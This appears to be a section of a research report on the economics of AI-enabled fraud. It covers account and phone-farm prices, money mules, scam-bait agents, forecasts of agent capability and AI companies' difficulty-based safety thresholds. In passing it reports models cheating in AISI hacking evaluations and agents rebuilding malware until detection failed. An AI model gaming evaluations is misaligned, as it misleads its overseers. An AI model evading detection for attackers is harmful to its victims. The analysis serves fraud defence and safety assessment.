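When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, purchases from one large provider worked 21% of the time and those from another worked more than 90% of the time. If a buyer had to pay for failures too, the lower success rate would raise the cost of a working account from $0.26 to about $1.24.

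Platforms also trust older accounts more than new ones, so sellers charge extra for accounts with a history. The table combines the Cambridge figures with prices from three other sources. *FunFoneFarm and the Off-the-Shelf Scam Economy* (Elizen, Santos and Sell, 2026) is a study of the market, written for the security company HUMAN. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* lists advertised prices. *Sindiket bekal telefon bimbit, kad sim untuk penipuan dalam talian tumpas* (Musa, 2026) reports on a Malaysian syndicate that supplied online fraudsters with phones. The last column is a judgement.

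| Item | Reported price | Source | Does AI make it cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone check for one new account | $0.08 to $4.93, depending on the country | University of Cambridge | No |
| Older account with a history | $20 | Elizen and colleagues | Slightly, since software can imitate normal use |
| Advertising account | £5 to €300 | DomainTools | No |
| Account that has passed an identity check | On sale, price not given | DomainTools | Possibly, through forged images |
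| Phone with a SIM card | RM300 to RM500 (very roughly $75 to $125) | Musa | No |

AI has little effect on most of these prices because they depend on SIM cards, handsets and identity documents. Police have started to target the suppliers. In late September 2026, Latvian officers seized 150 devices containing about 4,450 active SIM cards from addresses linked to one suspect, along with about €60,000 in cryptocurrency that they suspect may have been payment for the service (Daily Baltic, *Latvian police seize 150 devices in SIM-card scheme probe*, 2026). During a two-and-a-half-week operation in Singapore, police arrested 20 people and investigated 42 more for fraudulently registering SIM cards (AsiaOne, *20 people arrested, 42 under probe for fraudulently registering SIM cards*, 2026). In a British trial, a phone company's data helped the National Crime Agency find and disrupt SIM farms (Baldock,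 *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*, 2026).

It is unclear whether raids like these raise prices for long, but there is better evidence on regulation. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries. Japan's strict rules make Japanese numbers expensive, but on most platforms a fraudster can register an account with a cheap number from another country and use it elsewhere. Strict national rules therefore work best on apps such as WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from.

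### Phone farms

In a phone farm, one operator centrally controls dozens to thousands of handsets. Platforms can easily spot a single computer running a thousand accounts, but each account in a phone farm uses a real handset with a real network connection, so its activity is harder to tell from an ordinary person's.

Elizen and colleagues bought a phone farm kit, took it apart and studied the businesses around it. Mainstream shopping sites sold the hardware openly, other companies rented out virtual phones by the month, and the control software came with manuals and customer support. The researchers estimated the cost of running scams from a farm, including the content and some of the chat. A farm of 20 purchased phones would cost $5,000 up front and $450 a month, while one with 25 rented virtual phones would cost $2,970 a month with nothing up front. (The report's headline figure is $2,790,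 apparently a typo that swapped two digits.) Over a year, the purchased farm would cost $10,400 and the rented one $35,640, so renting suits people who lack savings or want to stop quickly.

AI mainly helps by writing the scripts that make the phones tap and scroll, which used to take programming skill. Elizen and colleagues say it does not run the phone farm by itself. Both of their budgets include money for "chatters", and the more expensive one includes $480 a month for people to talk to targets. These budgets cast doubt on their conclusion that work which once needed a team now takes "a subscription and a prompt". Neither budget includes anything for receiving or laundering victims' money.

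Hughes and colleagues think AI contributed substantially to the rise in forum discussion of phone farms in 2026. HUMAN sells software that detects such farms, and its report includes no count of how many exist or how many beginners run one successfully. There is therefore much stronger evidence that an ordinary user can buy a phone farm than that many have made money with one.

### Florêncio and Herley on money mules

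Florêncio and Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, argued that the bottleneck in online theft is getting the money out. They made the case for stolen bank passwords in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) and expanded it in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011).

Their argument starts from an American rule that limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly. If anyone with a password could easily send money irreversibly to an untraceable account, a dishonest customer could move their own savings to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not then afford to offer refunds, so such transfers must be hard to make. A stolen password therefore gives a thief access only to transfers that the bank can reverse.

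Because banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, thieves recruit money mules, often with offers of work from home. The thief sends stolen money to the mule's account, and the mule keeps a commission and forwards the rest by an irreversible method. When the bank discovers the theft, it takes the money back from the mule, who bears the loss.

Florêncio and Herley's main evidence is the price of stolen passwords. Sellers asked for at most 5% of the account balance, which suggests that emptying the account was the difficult and valuable part. Cisco estimated in 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for each available mule. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most made a single transfer and were worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang. If mules are that scarce, stealing fewer passwords would hardly reduce the amount of money stolen,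 because thieves already have far more passwords than they can use.

The same researchers had earlier suggested another possible reason for the low prices. Many sellers on criminal markets were cheats, so buyers would pay little for any password, genuine or not. Florêncio and Herley also point out that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale. The low prices are consistent with a shortage of mules but do not prove one.

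### When victims send the money themselves

Florêncio and Herley limited their conclusions to password theft from American consumers. In a romance or investment scam, the victim makes the payment. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati et al., 2026) explains that banks find these payments hard to detect because the customer, device and login are all genuine. These victims are also much less likely to get a refund than victims of unauthorised account fraud. A US Senate investigation found that in 2023 the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle refunded 12% of scams in which the customer had authorised the payment, compared with 38% of unauthorised account fraud. Even 38% is well below the near-automatic refunds that Florêncio and Herley assumed.

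The first two columns of the table show their example of a $9,000 theft. The other two apply the same amounts to a scam in which the victim sends the money to a mule.

| | Stolen password, before discovery | Stolen password, after the bank reverses it | Victim pays, no refund | Victim pays, bank refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 | +$900 | +$900 |
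| Banks | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$9,000 |
| Fraudster | +$8,100 | +$8,100 | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

In password theft, the money mule's main job is to turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one. Banks rarely reverse payments that victims authorise themselves, so this step is often unnecessary in those frauds. The fraudster still needs mules to hide where the money went and to replace accounts that banks freeze, but each account may last longer and handle more money.

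A case in Mumbai is consistent with this. Police there arrested three men who allegedly used 2,898 SIM cards but only ten bank accounts to move about 240 million rupees, according to Mid-Day's *Mumbai cyber fraud racket* (2026). That is an average of 24 million rupees per account, more than 20 times what Krebs's mules were worth. The men probably had access to other accounts, since police seized 88 bank passbooks. One case from another country also can't establish a trend.

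Some schemes don't need money mules. The dating studio that used Claude sold in-app coins. One of the fake dating profiles that contacted Elizen and colleagues sent them to a genuine trading platform, which would have paid the fraudster a commission on any deposit. In both cases, the victim's money goes through a legitimate payment system. Cashing out is therefore less of an obstacle for scams that can pass as ordinary business than for those that need a bank transfer to a stranger.

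Fraudsters can also buy cash-out as a service from specialised laundering groups, but there is no reliable public price. The 10% commission in Florêncio and Herley's example covers only the mule, not the people who recruit and supervise mules.

AI can't open a bank account in a real person's name, but it could help recruit people who already have one to move stolen money. Satyam and colleagues note that criminals find these money mules through fake job offers and romance scams, and agents already handle such conversations well. Supervising mules is harder. Florêncio and Herley point out that a mule who receives too much at once may keep it, while too many quick transfers make the bank suspicious.

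### More fraudsters, fewer victims each

Elizen and colleagues compare the price of a phone farm with the $27.8 billion that they say victims lose each year to romance and investment scams. The comparison is a poor guide to what a newcomer would earn, because the newcomer has to share the victims with other scammers.

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) applies an economic model of fishing to phishing. Anyone can fish in the open sea, so new boats keep arriving until the average boat earns no more than its crew could earn elsewhere. By then, overfishing may have reduced the total catch. Phishing works similarly, since each dollar a criminal steals is unavailable to the others, and people who have lost money become more careful with the rest.

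If *E* is the total hours of effort and *H*(*E*) is the amount stolen, the average return is *H*(*E*)/*E*. People keep joining until the average return falls to *a*, the cost of an hour's effort, including what the fraudster could have earned in other work. As an invented example, suppose the first hour of fraud earns $20 and each further hour lowers the average for everyone by two cents.

| Cost of an hour's effort (*a*) | Hours of fraud | Total stolen |
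|---|---|---|
| $15 | 250 | $3,750 |
| $10 | 500 | $5,000 |
| $5 | 750 | $3,750 |
| $1 | 950 | $950 |

Making fraud easier attracts more effort and lowers the average return. As effort grows, the total stolen rises at first, then falls. Herley and Florêncio assumed that phishing had already passed this peak, and concluded that easier phishing would reduce total losses. They also argued that more phishing is a sign that phishers are poor and have to work harder for less.

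Some evidence suggests that individual fraudsters earn little. When Elizen and colleagues set up dating profiles with a fake photo and a dull description, they received dozens of messages within days, most of them automated or fake, so many fraudsters would have been competing for a real user's attention. Hughes and colleagues describe a 2026 forum discussion in which people supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual work, roughly as the model predicts. Romance scammers on the forums also blamed paid adult-content sites and AI chatbots for taking their targets.

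Total losses do not seem to be falling, however. Satyam and colleagues cite US figures in which consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025, up from $12 billion in 2024. The FBI's separate count of online crime losses rose by 26% to $20.9 billion. Part of the increase may come from more people reporting, since complaints to the FBI passed one million for the first time. But if the model is right and the increase is real, either fraud has not yet peaked or the pool of money fraudsters can reach is growing.

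### Why the pool may be growing

Cheaper attempts could let fraudsters profit from groups that they previously ignored because too few people responded. In the earlier example, a worker cost $3.00 per target and an agent $0.30. If a successful scam brings in $600, the worker breaks even when one target in 200 pays, and the agent when one in 2,000 does.

Languages have a similar effect. A Chinese-speaking fraudster can now write to people in Japan or Indonesia, as some cases reported by AI companies show. Scammers posing as lawyers also targeted people who had already lost money, so past victims do not always leave the pool, although the fishing model assumes they do. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a British government figure that one adult in 14 has been a victim of cyber-enabled fraud. The large majority have not, though many of them would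 never pay.

Fraudsters may also start to deceive software that buys things for people. RUSI describes copycat websites of the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley, whose own site had closed. In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers to shoppers. The department store John Lewis said that AI agents accounted for 2.5% of its searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

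These forces probably outweigh saturation for now, at least for organised groups that can move between countries and types of scam. Saturation should affect newcomers most, because they tend to copy methods that are already popular. In 2023, one forum user guessed that 4,995 of 5,000 people who copied a successful AI-generated influencer would fail.

### Delays, refunds and bans

Banks can stop a fraud after the victim has paid, if they have time. Florêncio and Herley collected five of Krebs's reports of thefts from small organisations. Criminals took or tried to take about $5.0 million in total, and banks blocked or reversed about $4.0 million (80%) of it. These were large thefts that became news, so the usual rate may be lower. American rules also let banks hold deposits for longer if they exceed $5,000 or go into an account less than 30 days old, which makes new mule accounts less useful.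 Fast payment systems give banks less time, because the money may have moved on before anyone complains.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund consumers, charities and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into making a payment. A refund takes nothing from the fraudster, as the table of the $9,000 theft shows, so the rule can reduce fraud only by giving banks a reason to block more payments. Its effect on total losses is hard to separate from changes in reporting. The rules may also have a gap, because they define a scam as one that deceives "a consumer" and, as RUSI points out, do not specify what happens if the fraudster deceives an AI agent that pays invoices for its owner.

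The more often platforms and AI companies ban accounts, the more fraudsters must spend to replace them. If platforms closed every account on the farm with 25 rented phones once a month, replacing them at $20 each would cost $500. Weekly closures would cost about $2,200 a month, on top of the $2,970 for the farm, and would interrupt most conversations before a long scam could succeed. A month-long romance scam needs accounts that last a month, but a marketplace scam may need one for only an hour, so frequent bans should protect people more from long scams than from short ones.

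AI companies' bans have a similar limit, because open-weight models can already hold short scam conversations.

### Agents that pose as victims

Some defenders use AI agents that pretend to be victims and keep fraudsters talking, ideally until the fraudsters give the details of a mule account or cryptocurrency wallet. The defender then reports the account so that a bank can close it.

Human volunteers have long baited scammers to waste their time. Wasting an AI scammer's time achieves much less, since a short conversation cost only about 1.5 cents in Squire's marketplace test. Bait agents are therefore useful mainly because they expose accounts, which Florêncio and Herley considered the scarce resource.

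Satyam and colleagues modelled a contest between AI scammers and bait agents as a game in which the scammer doesn't know whether its target is a real victim or a bait agent. After each message, the scammer updates its estimate of how likely the target is to be real, then decides whether to continue, test the target or leave. It reveals payment details only at a late stage. It may lose a real victim by leaving too early, or an account by trusting a bait agent. Bait agents have limited resources too, since they need a new identity once scammers recognise them.

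In the researchers' simulations, scamming became unprofitable once bait agents made up a large enough share of targets. When scammers and defenders improved at the same pace, defenders gained more, at least under the model's starting assumptions. The researchers based the model's structure partly on a large real deployment of bait agents, but they have not shown that such agents reduced fraud in practice.

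A simpler calculation shows how the threshold depends on the price of replacing an account. Suppose a fraudster gains an average of $10 from each conversation with a real person, and one bait agent in five obtains the details of an account that costs $300 to replace. Each conversation with a bait agent costs the fraudster $60 on average, so scamming becomes unprofitable when about 14% of targets are bait. If a replacement account cost only $30, the threshold would be about 63%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that bait agents work best where identity checks and police action have already made receiving accounts expensive. Bait agents would do little against schemes that collect money through an app store or a genuine trading platform, because those schemes have no mule account to expose.

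## Forecasts of how fast the barrier falls

AI models change faster than bank accounts, SIM cards and victims do. A forecast of when each level of operator could run a largely autonomous scam therefore has to account for both how fast the models improve and slower processes, such as the time sellers take to turn a new ability into a product.

### How fast the models are improving

Researchers usually measure an agent's ability by its time horizon, a measure that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in March 2025. They time human experts on a set of tasks, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the agent's success to how long each task took the humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. Researchers track how many months the time horizon takes to double.

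AISI uses the method for hacking exercises, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how its estimate changed. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In May AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it has not published a newer doubling time since July.

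Other groups have found similar or faster rates. Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). According to METR's November 2026 figures, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

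| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, for the period since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AISI's calculation from METR's data, May 2026 | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software | 3.6 months | 10 times |

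The length of the time horizon is much less certain than its rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. AISI's estimates for the newest models rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and those models solved nearly all of them. METR also had too few long tasks until it added more, and in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

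Estimates also depend on how much computing testers allow. AISI's hacking estimates limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon from about two hours to 14 and made the past year's trend about 60% steeper. But AISI also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which could inflate scores if testers miss it.

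Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why task length is not the user's skill

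The skill barrier depends on the work left for the person, so it can change separately from a time horizon, which describes the work an agent can do. For example, OpenClaw's guided installer made agents easier to set up without improving any model. Conversely, a better model does little for ordinary users until somebody puts it in a product they can use.

The tests depend on skilled operators. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff choose a scaffold for each model, adjust it on practice tasks, restart failed runs and check for cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks per model. The tasks are self-contained and software can check the results. Agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the whole result. So a time horizon of a working week is good evidence of what a specialist can get from a model, but weak evidence of what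 a novice can.

People also confuse the length of a scam with the length of a task. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them side by side, and similar reasoning applies to a scam aimed at 1,000 people. Even one week-long conversation may involve little work. Participants in the trial by Gressel and colleagues had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, a minimum of under two hours over the week. The agent has to remember what it said earlier in the week, but it does not have to solve a week-long problem.

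Judgement may be a greater difficulty for AI agents. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises tests in which models designed new AI evaluations and scored philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored arguments less well than people did. Developers have improved models fastest in areas like coding, where software can check answers immediately. Fraud falls between these cases because a payment is easy to check but may come weeks after the message that persuaded the victim, and a target who stops replying rarely explains why.

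Extra computing may help less with conversation than with hacking, where an agent can test its own work. AISI found large gains on tasks that allow such testing, but every model reached its limit quickly on a set of healthcare conversations. If scam conversations are similar, the long time horizons that models achieve with very large computing budgets are a poor guide to their skill at deception.

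### The open-weight lag

Criminals who want a model that no developer supervises have to wait for an open-weight one. The open-weight lag is the time open-weight models take to match a closed model's ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on short hacking tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

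CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of a model from February, but its general ability to that of one from December 2025. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026. It estimates that the lag in general ability has been four months since January 2026, up from about three in late 2025. The lag is short on every measure, but it is not clearly shrinking.

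How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on how reliable the open-weight model has to be. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, about three months after closed models first did so. But K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Fraudsters can tolerate a high failure rate in cheap conversations, so the three-month lag is more relevant for those.

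Cost does not seem to be an obstacle. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run in AISI's comparison cost about $85 with either closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of the open-weight models. People who want to run a model at home may have to wait longer. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

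All of the evidence for a shorter lag between closed and open-weight models concerns hacking or general ability, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. The lag may already matter less for fraud, since open-weight models took more money than closed ones in Squire's marketplace test, and only open-weight models finished the simulated romance scam.

### Published forecasts

Companies that sell fraud protection have published the best-known forecasts. *Consumers lost $12.5 billion to fraud last year* (Gerut, 2026) describes one from Experian, a credit-reporting company that also sells fraud prevention. In January 2026 Experian predicted a "tipping point" for AI-enabled fraud that year, including automated romance scams run by bots with high emotional intelligence. One of its executives said that fraudsters could produce more convincing scams "with less expertise".

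Experian's forecast rests on the company's judgement and gives no numbers, so it is hard to tell whether it came true. Automated romance conversations did appear in 2026, most clearly in the dating apps that used Claude. But Experian's tipping point was mainly about shopping agents and who should be liable when they are involved in fraud. Its main statistic was a 25% rise in consumers' losses while the number of reports stayed level. That suggests larger losses per victim, which could have many causes besides AI.

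Wesselink, Narendra and colleagues (2026) make a more explicit argument in *Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams. Are Banks Ready?*, written for the consulting firm BCG. They say agents' abilities have grown tenfold a year since 2024, and that if this continues, models will be able in one to two years to run scams that last days or weeks. They expect the cost of running scams to fall by 90% or more, and the number of successful scams to at least double. BCG advises banks, and much of the article is about how banks should prepare.

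Wesselink and colleagues use a reasonable growth rate, since it matches METR's newest doubling time, but they apply a trend in the difficulty of tasks to the duration of scams. METR's horizon reached about a working week within five months of their article, at least seven months before their window opens in June 2027. Yet nobody has reported agents running week-long scams from start to finish. If their window is right, something other than task length must be holding agents back.

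Their dates are also slightly inconsistent. They say open models take six to 12 months to catch up with the best closed ones, which would put unsupervised week-long scam agents between December 2027 and June 2029. Yet they expect scammers to have such agents "within the next couple years". More importantly, their main scenario is a syndicate that retrains a model and runs thousands of agents on its own hardware, which requires specialists. They conclude that individuals and small teams could do the same, but allow no time for somebody to build a product those people could use.

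The boldest forecast comes from Incode, which sells identity verification. In August 2026 it said that agents could account for 90% of all fraud by 2028. As evidence, Incode collected documented cases of AI-enabled fraud and found that nine in ten belonged to types that an agent could carry out in full (Mitchell, 2026, *Autonomous AI agents could drive 90% of fraud by 2028*). The finding does not show that agents ran those cases, and because the collection included only AI-enabled fraud, it cannot show what share of all fraud involves AI.

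Losses in the known AI cases that Incode collected came to nearly $900 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in online crime losses that the FBI recorded for 2025 alone. Many AI cases go unrecognised, so the true share is probably higher, but agents would have to take over most of the world's fraud in about two years for the forecast to hold.

Incode also argues that losses have grown faster than the number of human scammers, citing a UN estimate of 300,000 trafficked workers in scam compounds. That figure leaves out scammers who were not trafficked. Workers could also handle more victims without agents by using AI to translate and draft messages.

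Incode's projection that US losses could rise as much as 25-fold is also hard to accept. A 25-fold rise would bring the FBI's figure to about $520 billion, more than INTERPOL's estimate for the whole world in 2025. It would take almost 18 years at the growth rate of nearly 20% a year that Incode gives for global scam losses.

All three companies have a commercial interest in emphasising early dates and large numbers, though this does not make their forecasts wrong. None of the forecasts estimates how long a tool that works for specialists takes to reach ordinary users.

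### A simple lag model

That delay can be estimated by adding up the steps between a new ability and its use by unskilled people:

*T* = *F* + *L* + *P* + *W*

*F* is the date when the best models, with a good scaffold, could run the scam if they did not refuse. *L* is the open-weight lag and *P* is the packaging lag. *W* is the time from the first product to wide use, when ordinary users can find a product that works.

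A largely autonomous scam here means one in which an agent contacts targets, talks to them for a week or more and asks for money. The operator supplies the accounts and supervises for no more than an hour a day. An operator level reaches its milestone when one in ten people at that level who tried, given a month and $1,000, would receive a payment from a real victim.

Both the one-in-ten threshold and the budget are arbitrary, and a lower threshold would make every date earlier. The milestones also stop at receiving the money, and fewer people would manage to cash out and keep it.

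The specialist milestone requires only *F* and *L*, because a specialist can build the scaffold. A generalist also has to wait for a kit or a set of public parts with instructions. An ordinary user has to wait for a finished service and then for it to spread. The table gives the values and the precedents for them.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of frontier ability (*F*) | July 2025, around the time of the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues | April 2026, when Claude was writing for 4,700 dating personas | June 2027, the start of BCG's window |
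| Open-weight lag (*L*) | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| Packaging lag to a kit (*P*) | 1 month, as with Auto-GPT and its first easy versions | 12 months, from the MCP standard to OpenClaw | 30 months, the shorter historical median |
| Packaging lag to a service (*P*) | 5 months, roughly from ChatGPT to the first paid criminal AI service | 20 months, from CryptoLocker to Tox | 72 months, as with exploit kits |
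| Time to wide use (*W*) | 4 months, as with OpenClaw | 12 months, as with ransomware kits | 60 months, as with DDoS-for-hire |
| **Specialist** (*F* + *L*) | November 2025 | October 2026 | April 2028 |
| **Generalist** (*F* + *L* + kit) | December 2025 | October 2027 | October 2030 |
| **Ordinary user** (*F* + *L* + service + *W*) | August 2026 | June 2029 | April 2039 |

The outer columns assume that every step is fast or every step is slow, which is much less likely than one fast or slow step. The low date for ordinary users is probably wrong, because it has already passed and no researcher or police force has described a product that would meet the milestone. A product on a Chinese-language messaging channel could have gone unnoticed, though. The middle date for specialists looks reasonable, because open-weight models completed the simulated romance scam in tests published soon after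 that date.

Some steps can overlap, so adding the lags may overstate the total delay. A seller can build a product on a closed model and replace it with an open-weight one later. The Telegram romance bot already offered several companies' models. If packaging and the open-weight lag begin together, the middle date for ordinary users moves from June 2029 to December 2028. Sellers can also gain customers with a simpler product, as that bot did, and then update it to be more autonomous. If that halved the time to wide use, the date would move to June 2028.

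Other steps must happen in order. Nobody can sell a working agent that depends on an ability no available model has, and a product has to exist before it can spread. But sellers can prepare for both steps by building the accounts, payment arrangements and customer support around a product in which people still do part of the work.

### The least certain lag

The next table changes one value at a time, keeping the others at their middle values, to show how far each step can move the date for ordinary users.

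| Value changed | Date with the low value | Date with the high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag | April 2029 | October 2029 | 6 months |
| Date of frontier ability | September 2028 | August 2030 | 23 months |
| Time to wide use | October 2028 | June 2033 | 56 months |
| Packaging lag to a service | March 2028 | October 2033 | 67 months |

The packaging lag affects the forecast date most, and it could exceed 72 months. With the historical median of ten and a half years, the date would be April 2038. A lag of ten years seems unlikely because sellers can now use established criminal markets, but there is no good way to rule out four or five.

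The speed of AI progress affects the forecast less than the packaging lag does. Suppose a convincing week-long scam requires a time horizon four times as long as the middle case assumes, which is two more doublings. That would delay every milestone by 16 months at AISI's oldest rate and by about seven at METR's newest. Using the slowest estimate instead of the fastest therefore adds about nine months, compared with 67 for the packaging lag. Researchers would improve the forecast more by tracking what criminals can buy than by refining the doubling time.

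### Dates and probabilities for each operator

The probabilities below are judgements based on the middle dates, shifted earlier to allow for overlap, with a long tail of later dates in case packaging is slow. The last column gives an 80% range for each milestone, with a 10% chance that it comes before the range and a 10% chance that it comes after.

| Operator | Already reached | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | 80% range |
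|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | Late 2025 to end of 2027 |
| Generalist | 25% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Early 2026 to end of 2030 |
| Ordinary user | 5% | 20% | 40% | 65% | Mid-2027 to mid-2030s |

Specialists have probably reached the milestone already. The dating-app studio and the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues both showed that specialists can automate the conversation. The main remaining doubt is whether agents can persuade victims to pay, since neither agent had to talk anyone into a bank transfer. A police case in which one or two people ran long scams with agents would confirm that the milestone has been reached. The probability that it has should fall if agents repeatedly fail in simulations with suspicious targets and account bans.

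The timeline for generalists is harder to estimate because the evidence conflicts. The agent in the RAND retest needed almost no expert guidance, but many forum users were still struggling with AI tools in July 2026. A generalist could probably already run a scam that ends within a day, such as Squire's fake delivery fee. A week-long scam is harder, partly because the accounts have to stay usable for longer.

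A controlled trial with novices would change this estimate most, in either direction. So would a public kit that people on several forums independently said had worked. If neither appears, a rise in forum questions about keeping agents running, rather than setting them up, would be a weaker sign that generalists were getting further.

Ordinary users can get parts of a complete fraud service, such as the Telegram bot and the chatbots on criminal marketplaces. The security company Rapid7 found that the criminal AI tools on sale in 2026 included fraud assistants and simple products for novices, but it still considered the market unstable and driven by hype. Nobody has documented a service that combines the conversation with victims, accounts and a way to be paid.

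Dishonest sellers could delay this milestone even after a working service appears. In the test of email-hacking services by Mirian and colleagues, only about 11% of sellers could do what they advertised. If the market for scam agents were similar and buyers chose sellers at random, nearly everyone who found a working product would have to succeed for one in ten buyers to receive a payment. Reviews and escrow could improve buyers' odds of finding a working product, which is one reason to expect the first successful products to appear on established marketplaces.

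The date for ordinary users should move earlier by a year or more if researchers find a scam agent that has kept the same name, a stable price and repeat customers for six months. A seller who takes a share of the proceeds instead of a fee would be even stronger evidence, because that seller earns nothing unless the customers succeed. The date should move later if platforms and phone companies make accounts much more expensive, or if police keep closing the marketplaces that hold buyers' money. A new model with a longer time horizon should move the date only slightly.

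## When "too difficult for ordinary users" stops being a sound safety argument

If the forecast is roughly right, the difficulty argument still holds for ordinary users, but only for a limited time. Anyone who relies on it needs to know its assumptions and what evidence would show that it no longer holds.

### What the argument assumes

The short version of the argument is that agents add little risk because ordinary users cannot set them up. That conclusion depends on several more assumptions, which the table lists. If all the premises in the table are true, agents will add little risk before the next assessment.

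| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one step of the fraud takes skill | Scam experiments, the history of agent software | Probably true of long scams, doubtful for scams that end within a day |
| AI does not supply that skill | Trials with novices | Unknown for fraud, weakening for hacking |
| Ordinary users cannot buy the difficult step from someone else | Criminal markets, cases reported by companies and police | False for the conversation, apparently still true for a whole fraud |
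| Skilled people will not do much more harm with agents | Cases reported by companies and police | Probably false |
| None of this will change before the next assessment | Forecasts | Depends on how soon the next assessment is |

If a task is no longer too difficult for ordinary users, the risk may still be small, but difficulty is not a good reason to think so. Assessors mostly test whether a task takes skill and whether a model supplies that skill, because they can do this in a laboratory, and they learn much less about what people can buy.

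Long scams are said to take skill largely because somebody has to respond when platforms close accounts. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that had agents do similar work. When a security product detected the group's malware, the agents rebuilt it until nothing detected it. The group was highly skilled and designed the system itself, so the case is evidence that agents can do this kind of upkeep, but not that an ordinary user could set them up to do it.

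### Where AI companies rely on difficulty

Many AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would need new protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists these thresholds as a feature shared by twelve companies' policies. Some thresholds depend on how much skill the user needs.

Meta (2025) made the reasoning explicit in its first safety framework. Its staff would test whether a model could do one essential part of a path to catastrophe. If it could not, Meta would conclude that nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe, "because this essential part is still a barrier". This is sound if the part is essential and people cannot get it anywhere else. But criminals combine tools, as the dating-app studio did with models from three companies.

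Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the second of three tiers for chemical and biological weapons if it gives "novice actors" meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which is closer to a generalist than to an ordinary user. This definition is cautious because generalists will be able to do most things before ordinary users can. OpenAI also measures the help against the tools available in 2021, so the standard does not loosen as everyday software improves.

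Meta's release decisions in 2026 show how quickly a judgement of this kind can go out of date. In April, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model's cybersecurity risk "moderate or lower", mainly because its hacking ability fell far short of what the company's attack scenarios required. On 3 June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gave the same rating to a version with longer reasoning, partly because people could use it only through a chat window, without the tools that an agent needs. Meta also relied on its earlier tests of the original model with such tools.

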